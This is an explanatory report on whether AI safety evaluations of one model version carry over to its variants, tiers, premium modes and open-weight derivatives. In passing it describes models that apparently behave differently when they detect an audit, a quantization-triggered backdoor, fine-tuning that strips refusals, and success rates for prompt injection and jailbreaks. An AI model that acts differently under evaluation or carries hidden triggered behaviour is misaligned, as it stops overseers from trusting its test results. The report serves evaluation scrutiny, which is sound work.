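The card for its predecessor, Sonnet 5, shows how Anthropic can justify lighter treatment for a weaker model. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 5 did not advance the capability frontier, but it still ran cybersecurity tests and reported four of them in depth. Sonnet 5 was significantly less capable than Mythos 5 in these tests, so Anthropic gave it safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8, two older models that were more capable than Sonnet 5 but far less capable than Mythos 5. Because Anthropic tested Sonnet 5 before choosing its safeguards, it did not have to infer the model's ability from its tier.

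The table below compares the cybersecurity findings and safeguards for recent models.

| Model | Ability on cybersecurity tests | Cybersecurity safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | Well below Mythos 5 | Similar to Opus 4.7 and 4.8 |
| Opus 5 | Below Mythos 5.1 on almost all tests | Less likely to trigger than Fable 5.1's |
| Fable 5.1 | Same weights as Mythos 5.1, which equals or beats Mythos 5 | Wide safety margin, so some harmless requests blocked |
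| Opus 5.5 | Equals or beats Mythos 5.1 | Same policy as Opus 5, about as robust as Fable 5.1's |

Haiku is Anthropic's small, fast tier. Anthropic's *System Card* (October 2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 includes tests of safeguards, behavior as an agent, alignment, cheating on tasks and potential help with dangerous weapons. Anthropic released the model under AI Safety Level 2, which has lighter protections than the Level 3 it was using for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. Its stated reason was that testing had shown only limited risk in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

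In Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, Haiku 4.5 had a lower overall rate of misaligned behavior than the larger Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1. Anthropic could not have learned this from the larger models' results, which would have led it to overestimate Haiku's rate.

Later models don't follow a simple order either. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the best results so far on its automated behavioral audit, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 then did slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behavior but better than Mythos 5 and the cheaper, less capable Sonnet 5. Opus 5, which did best, is in the middle of the range. Readers can see these differences because Anthropic puts each tier through an audit of this kind.

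Anthropic carries some of its broader reasoning over from one model to another. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues at length that catastrophic harm from misalignment is unlikely. The argument centers on Mythos 5 and a model called "Model 2", and a separate section covers other models. The report cites experience with earlier Claude models as evidence that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the newer ones. New system cards update this argument instead of rebuilding it. For example, Anthropic referred to the August report when it rated the alignment risk of Opus 5.5 as low.

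This saves work, but a mistake in the shared argument would affect every model that depends on it. The report lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale, in which case experience with earlier models would be a poor guide to a much larger one.

### How the cards identify the tested version

Unless Anthropic specifies otherwise, each result in the 5.1 card comes from the final snapshot of Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1. Each section also names the configuration it evaluated. This avoids a common problem with system cards, where a number could come from an earlier snapshot that behaved differently from the released model.

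Anthropic uses the word "safeguards" inconsistently. The card's summary describes Mythos 5.1 as having more permissive safeguards than Fable 5.1, but the section on evaluations describes it as having none. Anthropic also uses "no safeguards" for the helpful-only version. Mythos 5.1 has learned to refuse harmful requests, and it refused malicious coding and computer-use tasks about as often as other recent Claude models. A helpful-only version lacks that training. "No safeguards" can therefore mean only that a model has no filters around it, or that it will also attempt almost anything a user asks.

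When Mythos 5.1 was released in September, approved life-science users could get it with looser biology safeguards, but the equivalent program for cybersecurity was still to come. The Mythos model a customer used might therefore have had more filters than the one tested.

Testing a helpful-only version lets Anthropic measure abilities that the fully trained version's refusals would hide. For example, one test measures how well a model can plan and run a covert campaign to sway opinion, using simulated people as targets. The fully trained version of Opus 5 refused the tasks, and the helpful-only version performed well below the level needed to run such a campaign on its own.

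The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the models' scores were close to the test's ceiling and real people may react differently from simulated ones. A helpful-only version of Opus 5.5 scored slightly lower on the same test.

Anthropic reviews records from training for signs that the model cheats, lies or reasons about how a grader will score it, and interviews earlier snapshots of the model as part of its welfare assessment. Outside evaluators may receive a version trained against harmful behavior, a version without that training, or both.

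The 5.1 card's general rules set no default for reasoning effort, so readers have to look for the setting test by test. A mistake in the June card shows why this matters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 first reported that Fable 5 did best at max effort on Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a vending-machine business. Two days later, Anthropic corrected this to high effort. A tester who relied on the original card and ran only the max setting would have missed the model's best performance.

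In the same correction notice, Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. These figures showed capability results, so the error probably had little effect on any safety decision. But in a safeguard test, the same error could lead readers to attribute the effect of Fable's filters to Mythos, which runs without them. Anthropic also updated the card's description of a safeguard around AI development, which now sends requests to an Opus model, and removed a footnote about how models behaved under the earlier design. Readers can see from the public changelog that the product described in the card had changed.

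Some cards state which safeguards applied to a whole group of tests. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent in its coding tool, Claude Code, and in computer-use settings "without the additional safeguards we apply in production". The model refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared, and it helped most often with harmless security work and with tasks that could serve either attack or defense. Like OpenAI's jailbreak tests, these results don't measure the protection that the filters add.

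Anthropic also tested how Mythos 5.1 responds to harmful requests on claude.ai, its chat service, where a system prompt adds safety instructions to every conversation. These instructions improved the model's answers both to single requests and in longer conversations. A business that connects to the model directly and writes its own system prompt may not get the same benefit.

Testing without safeguards also has risks. Anthropic described four incidents in cybersecurity evaluations built by a single partner. The models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard for such tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic then used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts flagged by an initial scan of its records, and found no other incidents of similar or worse severity.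 Anthropic explained in the 5.1 card that it raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of disclosures about model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Praise and criticism from outside readers

paddo credits the 5.1 card with showing openly what Fable's safeguards cost. When Fable 5 returned in July after a US export ban, users complained that it had become less capable. An outside benchmarking group found that the weights were the same and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. In September Anthropic put Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in the same benchmark table. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a computer's command line, and a footnote attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards. According to paddo, the affected tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

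Anthropic accepts that its classifiers block some harmless work. It chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattacks than its predecessor, and it is still trying to make the classifiers more accurate. Customers can judge this trade-off because Anthropic published both scores instead of a single score for "the model".

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but complains that the card doesn't make clear what score would have met the threshold. Anthropic gives substantive reasons for its decision, including the model's poor judgment about novelty and the low feasibility scores. But the criticism is fair, because readers can't check whether Anthropic applies the same standard each time if they don't know how much better the next model would have to do.

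He disagrees more strongly about AI research, where Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic based a similar decision partly on internal measures that did not show a sustained doubling of the pace due to AI. METR's central estimate is just below that level and its upper one well above it. More tests of individual Claude models would not settle this dispute, because it concerns the pace of work across the whole company.

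Another criticism concerns how far readers can trust the alignment results. Anthropic uses interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, to look for signs that the model treats an audit as a test and acts differently because of it. It found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) credits the company with a serious effort to measure this awareness but finds its account of how common the awareness is confusing and incomplete.

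cheema also faults the card for giving little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behavior. As with metagaming in OpenAI's models, awareness may make the results look too good, but they could also look too bad if Mythos 5.2 takes more risks because it thinks nothing is real. The figures do at least allow comparison across several Claude models. But a ranking of Claude models by audit score could still be wrong if awareness affects some of them more than others.

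## What do Google, xAI and the makers of open-weight models test?

Google publishes cards for individual Gemini models but has tended to write one detailed safety report per generation. xAI tests Grok mainly in one of its two modes. Makers of open-weight models face a harder problem, because anyone can download the weights and create new versions after the release.

### Google: one detailed report per family

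Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. On April 2 a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later Google still had not published a card, as Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. In 2023 Google had promised the White House a report, including safety evaluations, for every major public release more powerful than the current state of the art.

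Google published its six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on April 16. In it, the company said that it would publish a detailed technical report once per model family and that separate reports on dangerous capabilities would follow. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, thought the model card might be thin because Google had not finished its safety tests, or because it had decided to withhold the results until the model was available to all users. He also worried that, under a once-per-family rule, Google might stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions, such as models adapted for coding or cybersecurity. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) noted that these versions can behave very differently from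 the model they come from.

There was already good evidence for that last point. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, and largely removed its refusals. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the safety training, though less. A company that adapts a model for coding could therefore make it less safe by accident.

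### How Google decides what to retest

By May 9, Google had added dangerous-capability results to the card and released a newer snapshot of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The updated *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) has separate columns for the March and May snapshots. The May column reads "N/A" for three of the four risk areas.

Google justifies skipping those tests with a safety buffer. It sets an alert threshold below each capability threshold, which it calls a critical capability level. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the capability threshold.

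Suppose the alert threshold on some test is 60 points and the capability threshold is 80. A model that scores 55 is below the alert threshold, and no new model can reach 80 before the next round of testing as long as none gains more than 20 points. This reasoning fails if models improve faster than that, so Google also tests when it sees an exceptional jump in capability.

The March snapshot had reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity, so the buffer no longer covered that area. Google repeated some of the cybersecurity tests on the May snapshot, which solved 22 of 48 challenges on the main benchmark, one more than the March snapshot. Repeating these tests was sensible because the update had mostly improved the model's coding. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, rose from 70.4% to 75.6%, while its scores in mathematics and science fell slightly.

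Google used the same reasoning across generations. Based on its tests of Gemini 2.0, it was confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any capability threshold. This was correct, but 2.5 Pro did reach the alert threshold for cybersecurity, which left its successors little buffer before the capability threshold.

The two Pro models that followed have results of their own in every risk area.

| Risk area | 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 2.5 Pro, May 2025 | 3 Pro, November 2025 | 3.1 Pro, February 2026 |
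|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Tested | Carried over | Tested | Tested |
| Cybersecurity | Tested | Partly retested | Tested | Tested |
| AI research | Tested | Carried over | Tested | Tested |
| Deception and misalignment | Tested | Carried over | Tested | Tested |
| Harmful manipulation | Not yet a risk area | Not yet a risk area | Tested | Tested |

### Gemini 3.1 Pro and the card it refers to

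Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the model as based on Gemini 3 Pro. Readers have to consult the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) for the model's architecture, training data, known limitations, safety policies, and risks and mitigations, and Google's separate report on Gemini 3 Pro for further details of the dangerous-capability tests.

Some of that material can safely serve both models. Google DeepMind chose scenarios for its weapons tests using published research, case studies and expert surveys, and it called its estimates of the possible harm highly uncertain. Such scenarios, like an attacker seeking help with a pathogen, change little between November and February. But the test results can change a great deal, and the 3.1 Pro card shows how much a reader would have missed by relying on the results for 3 Pro.

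The older model's results would have been a good guide to the newer model's in one area, manipulation. The highest odds ratio for changing people's beliefs, compared with a non-AI method, was 3.6 for both models. But on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the average score rose from 1.04 to 1.27, where 1 represents human performance. In one task, 3.1 Pro cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. It also improved at cybersecurity but stayed below the capability threshold.

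The largest change was in situational awareness, a model's ability to work out facts about its own circumstances, such as how often someone is overseeing it. Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 challenges testing this ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three challenges that no earlier model could solve consistently, but its results on others were erratic. Google ran most of these tests in Deep Think, its premium mode, so the extra computing may explain part of the improvement. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google describes as the "next iteration" of a model, gained abilities relevant to the risk of losing control of AI.

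Google's results on everyday harmful content are harder to use because it reports them only as differences from an earlier model. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of policy violations was 10.4 percentage points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's for text, but 3.1 points higher for images. Google reviewed the flagged answers by hand and found that the regressions were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the differences from 3 Pro were all below half a point.

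Neither card gives the rate itself, so a reader cannot tell whether a model breaks the rules in 1% of cases or 20%. Readers also cannot calculate the rate by adding up the differences across generations, because Google keeps revising its tests and warns that results from different cards are not directly comparable. The Gemini 3 Pro card lists vulnerability to jailbreaks as one of the model's two main risks but does not report how often jailbreaks succeed. By contrast, readers can compare scores on harmful requests across a whole family of OpenAI models.

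### Flash and Flash-Lite

Flash is Google's faster, cheaper tier, and Flash-Lite is even cheaper. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) refers readers to the family's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), for more detail. That report describes the whole family's safety record as robust compared with the 1.5 and 2.0 generations.

The current Flash models have their own cards, but each is based on another model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) lists 3.7 Flash as the model's base. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) lists 3.6 Flash, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) lists 3.5 Flash, and the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) lists 3 Flash. Google built 3 Flash from the reasoning foundation of Gemini 3 Pro, according to the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), so 3.8 Flash is five steps removed from 3 Pro. *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) lists 3 Pro directly as that model's base.

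The web version of the 3.5 card, *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, refers readers to the 3 Flash card, published five months earlier, for known limitations and acceptable use. Rules about acceptable use apply to any model, so referring to the older card for them is reasonable, but doing so for limitations is riskier because they can change with training.

A model's descent from an earlier one is also a poor reason to apply the earlier model's dangerous-capability results to it. Gemini 3.8 Flash came out ten months after 3 Pro, and Google credits it with advances in software engineering and in work as an agent, two skills that are useful in cyberattacks. The usual argument that a smaller model can do less holds only when the larger model is about the same age. Assessing 3.8 Flash requires test results for that model, or at least for a recent model known to be stronger in the same field.

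Detailed safety reports remained rare for this generation of models. In July 2026, Google DeepMind listed a full safety report for only one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on its frontier safety page. By then it had also released Gemini 3.1 Pro and several Flash models.

Google now also offers the kind of specialist version that worried Bankston. Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, available to vetted defenders through the Fairwind Program, has looser cybersecurity safeguards than ordinary 3.8 Flash, according to i-SCOOP. Results for ordinary 3.8 Flash therefore can't show which requests Flash Cyber will carry out.

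### Gemini 4

Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on September 30, 2026, as Mills (2026) reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October and, at more than 90 pages, is far longer than the earlier cards. It covers three misuse areas (weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation) and loss of control. It has sections on outside testing in each misuse area and on whether the model detects when it is being tested and deliberately underperforms.

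The report also covers subjects that the Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro cards leave out or treat briefly. One chapter covers safeguards, including how Google rates the severity of a jailbreak and how well the model resists attack in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. An alignment assessment covers cheating and overreach. Google found no significant overall acceleration of AI research, although AI is automating some parts of the work while humans remain involved.

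Three more models followed in November:

- Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google opened to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on November 10, according to Kavukcuoglu (2026) in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*;
- Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a fast, cheap model for everyday tasks and agents, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* on November 12;
- Gemini 4 Neon, a model for complex coding and analysis at a lower cost, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* on November 18.

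Neon ranks below Carbon and above Hydrogen, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon*. A security variant of Neon goes first to defenders in the Fairwind Program.

Google arranged the Argon report by risk and published it before Carbon, Neon or Hydrogen came out. Its results are only proxies for those three models, useful mainly as an upper limit on dangerous capability if Argon is the strongest of the four. They also don't cover the security variant of Neon, which needs its own safeguard tests for the same reason as Flash Cyber.

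### xAI: one mode tested in full

xAI's Grok 4.20 can run as a single agent or as several agents working together. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated April 7, reports results for the single-agent mode unless it states otherwise. The multi-agent mode has results for only some of the tests.

| Grok 4.20 card, April 2026 | Single-agent | Multi-agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous capability** | | |
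| Biology and chemistry | Tested | No result |
| Cybersecurity | Tested | No result |
| Manipulation | Tested | No result |
| **Safeguards** | | |
| Harmful requests in chat | Tested | Tested |
| Jailbreaks in chat | Tested | Tested |
| Harmful tasks for agents | Tested | No result |
| Malicious instructions hidden in data | Tested | No result |
| **Alignment** | | |
| Honesty under pressure | Tested | No result |
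| Flattery and overconfidence | Tested | Tested |
| Automated alignment audit | Tested | No result |

For harmful requests in chat, xAI reused the test from its *Grok 4 Model Card* (last updated August 2025). The test consists of several thousand harmful requests in six languages, each sent as a single message, and a second model judges whether Grok helped. xAI applied it to what it calls the "underlying model". The product adds an input filter. xAI says the filter refuses almost all direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge, but the card gives no figure for it.

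Reusing a test makes it possible to compare generations. But Grok 4.20 had a violation rate of 0.00 in both its single-agent and multi-agent modes, so this test can no longer detect a difference between them. Even with jailbreaks added, the highest violation rates were only 0.01 for the single agent and 0.02 for multiple agents.

The model did much worse as an agent than in chat, so its chat results are a poor guide to its safety as an agent. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out malicious tasks such as fraud and harassment, the single agent had a violation rate of 30% without any jailbreak. On AgentDojo, which tests agents with malicious instructions hidden in the data they read, 33% of attacks succeeded.

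These two tests are also missing for the multi-agent mode, where they would have been most informative because one agent might catch another's mistake or pass on a malicious instruction it has read. xAI would have to run the tests to find out which effect is stronger.

xAI explains one of the gaps. The honesty test, MASK, pressures a model to lie and then checks its answer against what it states in a neutral setting. To run it, the tester has to replace the system prompt, which interferes with the instructions that each agent receives. This is a real technical obstacle, but it means that the improvement in honesty since Grok 4, from a dishonesty rate of 43% to 27%, applies only to the single agent.

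Where xAI tested both modes, the differences were mostly small. Multiple agents were slightly less likely than a single agent to change a correct answer to please the user (3% against 4%) and slightly more likely to adapt their views to the user's beliefs (38% against 35%). Multiple agents were clearly worse at judging their own accuracy. On a set of very hard questions, their stated confidence typically differed from their actual accuracy by 26 percentage points, compared with 19 for a single agent.

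The alignment audit gives a reason to test every new release. In chat, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse less often than Grok 4.1, at 14% compared with 33%. But when the system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of cases, compared with 20% for Grok 4.1 and 16% for Grok 4. xAI attributes the increase to the model's improved ability to follow system prompts. Businesses that build on a model write their own system prompts, so this weakness matters most for versions that reach users through other companies.

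xAI ran its dangerous-capability tests before applying safeguards. Grok 4.20 scored 54% on a virology troubleshooting test, against a human baseline of 22%, and 53% on CyBench, a set of hacking challenges. The written summary places the model below the human baseline in planning DNA cloning, but the table has it above, at 67% against 60%. xAI judged that the model did not add substantially to cybersecurity risk because it did not exceed the best existing models. That argument concerns the single agent, and several agents working together might solve more of the challenges.

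Outside evaluators tested refusals and looked for deception and scheming in an early snapshot of Grok 4.20. The model's card does not include their findings, and it has no separate results for fast, reasoning or non-reasoning versions. This is less coverage than in the November 2025 card for Grok 4.1, where xAI reported results for thinking and non-thinking versions separately.

### Open-weight models

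A company that runs a model on its own computers can place filters around it and withdraw it if something goes wrong. The developer can do neither once people have downloaded the weights. Those people can remove the filters, train the model further, compress it or combine it with another. A test of the released version therefore doesn't set an upper limit on what modified versions can do.

Some developers have published little even about the version they released. Meta's card for Llama 4, an open-weight family, was about as short as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and safety experts criticized it too, as Kahn and Nolan reported.

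OpenAI tried to account for later changes when it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) acted as a well-equipped attacker might, training the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they rewarded it for solving tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges in a coding environment.

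The resulting models still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss increased the biological capability available to the public at most slightly. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

This test is much more informative than a test of the released model alone, because an attacker with less skill and computing power than OpenAI would probably achieve less. But its conclusion holds only for a limited time, because an attacker can return to the same weights years later with better training methods, better tools and data from stronger models. o3 was also a convenient model to compare against in 2025, but a future open-weight model could easily surpass it.

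OpenAI did this training on gpt-oss-120b only. The two models' shared model card reports separate results for the smaller gpt-oss-20b on harmful requests and jailbreaks, but its dangerous capability after malicious training has to be inferred from the larger model. This is reasonable, since the two models are closely related and the same training should produce a weaker result in the smaller one. But gpt-oss-20b can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, so many more people can use and modify it.

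In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released six smaller, distilled models alongside its R1 reasoning model. It made them by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs, and it published their scores in mathematics, science and coding. Each distilled model derives from both R1 and another developer's model, and neither source model's safety results establish how it will behave.

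*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou et al., 2025) compared distilled R1 models with the safety-trained models they came from. It found that training on R1's answers had taught the models to reason but made them less safe. A user who relied on Meta's safety tests of the original Llama model would therefore have overestimated the safety of the distilled version.

Compression changes a model without new training data. The most common method, quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, which makes it far cheaper to run. Another method, pruning, removes some of the weights.

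*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) applied five compression techniques to three leading models and measured eight aspects of trustworthiness, including fairness, privacy and resistance to attack. Models quantized to 4 bits were about as trustworthy as the originals. Quantizing to 3 bits or pruning half of the weights made models significantly less trustworthy. In normal circumstances, the original's results are therefore a fair substitute for testing a moderately quantized version.

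Tests of a full-size model are not a fair substitute for tests of its quantized version if someone has tampered with the model. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira and colleagues (2024) trained a model to misbehave and quantized it. They then retrained the full-size version to behave well, while keeping every weight within the range that rounds to the same quantized value. The full-size model looked harmless in tests, but anyone who quantized it got a harmful version that could, for example, write insecure code.

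No developer can test every version of a model that compression and fine-tuning make possible. Five sizes, four levels of compression and 1,000 fine-tuned variants of each combination would make 20,000 versions, and most would appear after the developer had published its results. The developer can test every size and compressed version it releases. For versions made by others, it can estimate the worst case, as OpenAI did, and measure how much training it takes to remove the model's refusals. It can also publish its safety tests for others to run, so that anyone who fine-tunes or distills the model can check the result.

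## Are premium modes that spend more computing tested separately?

OpenAI, Google and xAI each sell a premium mode that uses more computing for every answer, and each has published only partial safety results for it. These modes run on the developer's own computers, so the developer could test them fully before selling them, unlike the open-weight variants that outsiders make after a release. OpenAI usually tests its Pro mode less on the grounds that it has the same weights as the ordinary model. The strength of this argument depends on how much the extra computing adds and whether the tests of the ordinary model already accounted for it.

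### How parallel attempts raise a score

In parallel test-time compute, attempts at the same question differ because the model picks its words partly at random, and an early difference can lead to a different method and answer. A model that compares the attempts, a program that checks them or a simple vote can then reduce them to one answer.

If each attempt independently has a probability p of being right, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model that is right only 5% of the time therefore has a 1 − 0.95^16, or about 56%, chance of producing at least one right answer in 16 attempts.

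The user gains only if the selector picks that answer. For example, a checker might accept 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the mode might show the user one of the accepted answers at random. If 5 of 100 attempts are right, the checker accepts on average 4.5 of them and 9.5 of the 95 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only 32% of the time. The checker accepts at least one of 16 attempts in 91% of cases, so the user gets a right answer about 29% of the time (0.91 × 0.32). That is about half the 56% a perfect selector would achieve, but nearly six times the rate for a single attempt. A selector that chose among the attempts at random would be right 5% of the time, the same as a single attempt.

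Voting needs no checker. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, a majority of three votes is right 64.8% of the time (0.6³ = 0.216 for all three being right, plus 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432 for exactly two). If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same vote lowers its accuracy to 35.2%, because voting strengthens whichever answer the model already favors. OpenAI uses voting in one of its own safety tests, the tacit knowledge test, where it scored GPT-6 Sol and Luna by the consensus of 32 attempts.

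For some tasks, the user can always tell which attempt succeeded. An attacker who breaks into a network can see that the attack worked, so one success among many failures is enough. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network in 1 of 10 attempts, though the later GPT-5.6 card gives 2 of 10. Even at the lower rate, 16 independent attempts would have about an 81% chance of at least one success. Advice on a failed laboratory experiment is harder to check because someone has to go back to the laboratory and try it.

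Real attempts are not independent, though the formula assumes they are. The table below compares the formula's predictions with OpenAI's reported results on SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test, and AISI's results on expert-level hacking tasks.

| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, SRE-Bench | 88.0% | 99.2% (4 attempts) | 99.98% |
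| GPT-5.6 Sol, SRE-Bench | 55.9% | 68.7% (4 attempts) | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.5, AISI expert tasks | 66.7% | 90.5% (5 attempts) | 99.6% |
| GPT-5.4, AISI expert tasks | 52.4% | 71.4% (5 attempts) | 97.6% |

The formula predicts too high a score because a test mixes tasks the model almost always solves with tasks it almost never solves. If a model always solved one half of a test and never the other, it would score 50% whether it had one attempt or a hundred. Extra attempts help only with the tasks in between, and their number varies by test, so nobody can calculate a premium mode's score from the ordinary model's average.

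### How OpenAI has handled its Pro modes

OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025 without its own system card. It referred readers to the o3 card because the two used the same underlying model. Two months later, it called its results for GPT-5 Thinking "strong proxies" for GPT-5 Pro and did not repeat most of the tests.

OpenAI made an exception for biology. It said it measured GPT-5 Pro separately there because parallel computing can raise some scores and GPT-5 Thinking was already near the High threshold. This rule is sensible, because a modest gain matters most when the ordinary model is just short of a threshold. But OpenAI did not visibly apply it to the next Pro modes. The cards for GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and GPT-5.4 (March 2026) covered only the ordinary Thinking models.

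Two outside safety researchers discovered this gap by accident while evaluating Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. They wanted to compare it with GPT-5.2 Thinking on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks. OpenAI's own test on published laboratory protocols uses questions adapted from the same benchmark. The AI model helping the researchers ran GPT-5.2 Pro by mistake and used $6,000 of computing. They noticed that Pro did considerably better than the ordinary model. On questions about figures in scientific papers, Pro scored roughly 78% without tools, about the same as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with tools.

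They looked for official safety results to compare with their own and found none for GPT-5.2 Pro or the new GPT-5.4 Pro. In a March 2026 post, they argued that GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the best model in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research and cyberattacks. They also guessed that GPT-5.2 Pro had been the best model for potentially dangerous biology for at least two months, until Opus 4.6 came out in February. OpenAI had published some capability scores for GPT-5.4 Pro but no safety tests.

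The researchers did not expect GPT-5.4 Pro to cause a catastrophe, largely because OpenAI's classifiers and other protections would still apply to it. They worried more about the precedent and about outsiders misjudging what current models could do.

They later corrected the post after readers pointed out that the gap went back at least to o3-pro, that other people had complained about it then, and that Pro was probably the Thinking model with extra software around it. They withdrew their statement that the safety community had largely ignored the problem, but kept their proposal for quick independent tests. The correction weakens the charge that OpenAI had released an untested model. It does not affect the observation that the same weights did noticeably better at biology with more computing, although this came from a single unplanned run.

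Seven weeks after GPT-5.4, OpenAI stated its policy more clearly. It generally treats GPT-5.5's results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro's, but tests Pro separately "in certain cases" where the Pro setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed.

| Pro mode | Release | Safety results in OpenAI's cards |
|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | June 2025 | Carried over from o3 |
| GPT-5 Pro | August 2025 | Carried over, except in biology |
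| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | None |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | None |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Carried over, with some separate tests |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | September 2026 | None |

### Do results carry over because the weights are the same?

OpenAI has given its reason only briefly, but defenders of the practice have filled in the argument.

1. Pro draws all its attempts from the ordinary model, so it has no knowledge that the ordinary model lacks.
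2. Anyone with access to the ordinary model can ask the same question many times and have another model choose the best answer.
3. A developer that releases the ordinary model must therefore already have shown that it is safe when an attacker uses it in this way.
4. If it has shown this, Pro adds no new danger.

The first two steps are mostly right. An outsider cannot copy Pro exactly, because OpenAI does not reveal the full reasoning behind each attempt and Pro's selector may depend on that reasoning. But the outsider can ask for a summary of the reasoning with every answer, and should be able to copy Pro fairly closely that way.

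The third step is the weak point because it describes what a developer should have shown, and testing the ordinary model with one attempt per question doesn't show it. The argument works if the developer tested the ordinary model with about as much computing as Pro uses, or if the ordinary model was so far below the threshold that extra attempts could not bring it up to the threshold.

Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, objected to the missing system card for o3-pro. He argued that developers adopted the term "system card" because "the model isn't the only thing that matters". If OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results and had other launches to prepare, he wanted it to admit this openly, arguing that cutting corners becomes more dangerous as models improve. Mowshowitz said that o3-pro's scores were presumably different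 from o3's, and he wanted to see them on the same charts.

The GPT-5.5 card largely satisfies Brundage, because OpenAI says in it that it is carrying results over and explains why it makes exceptions. Mowshowitz's complaint is harder to answer with argument alone. A reader who wants to know how capable the product is needs its score, even if the developer is right that the score won't change any safety decision.

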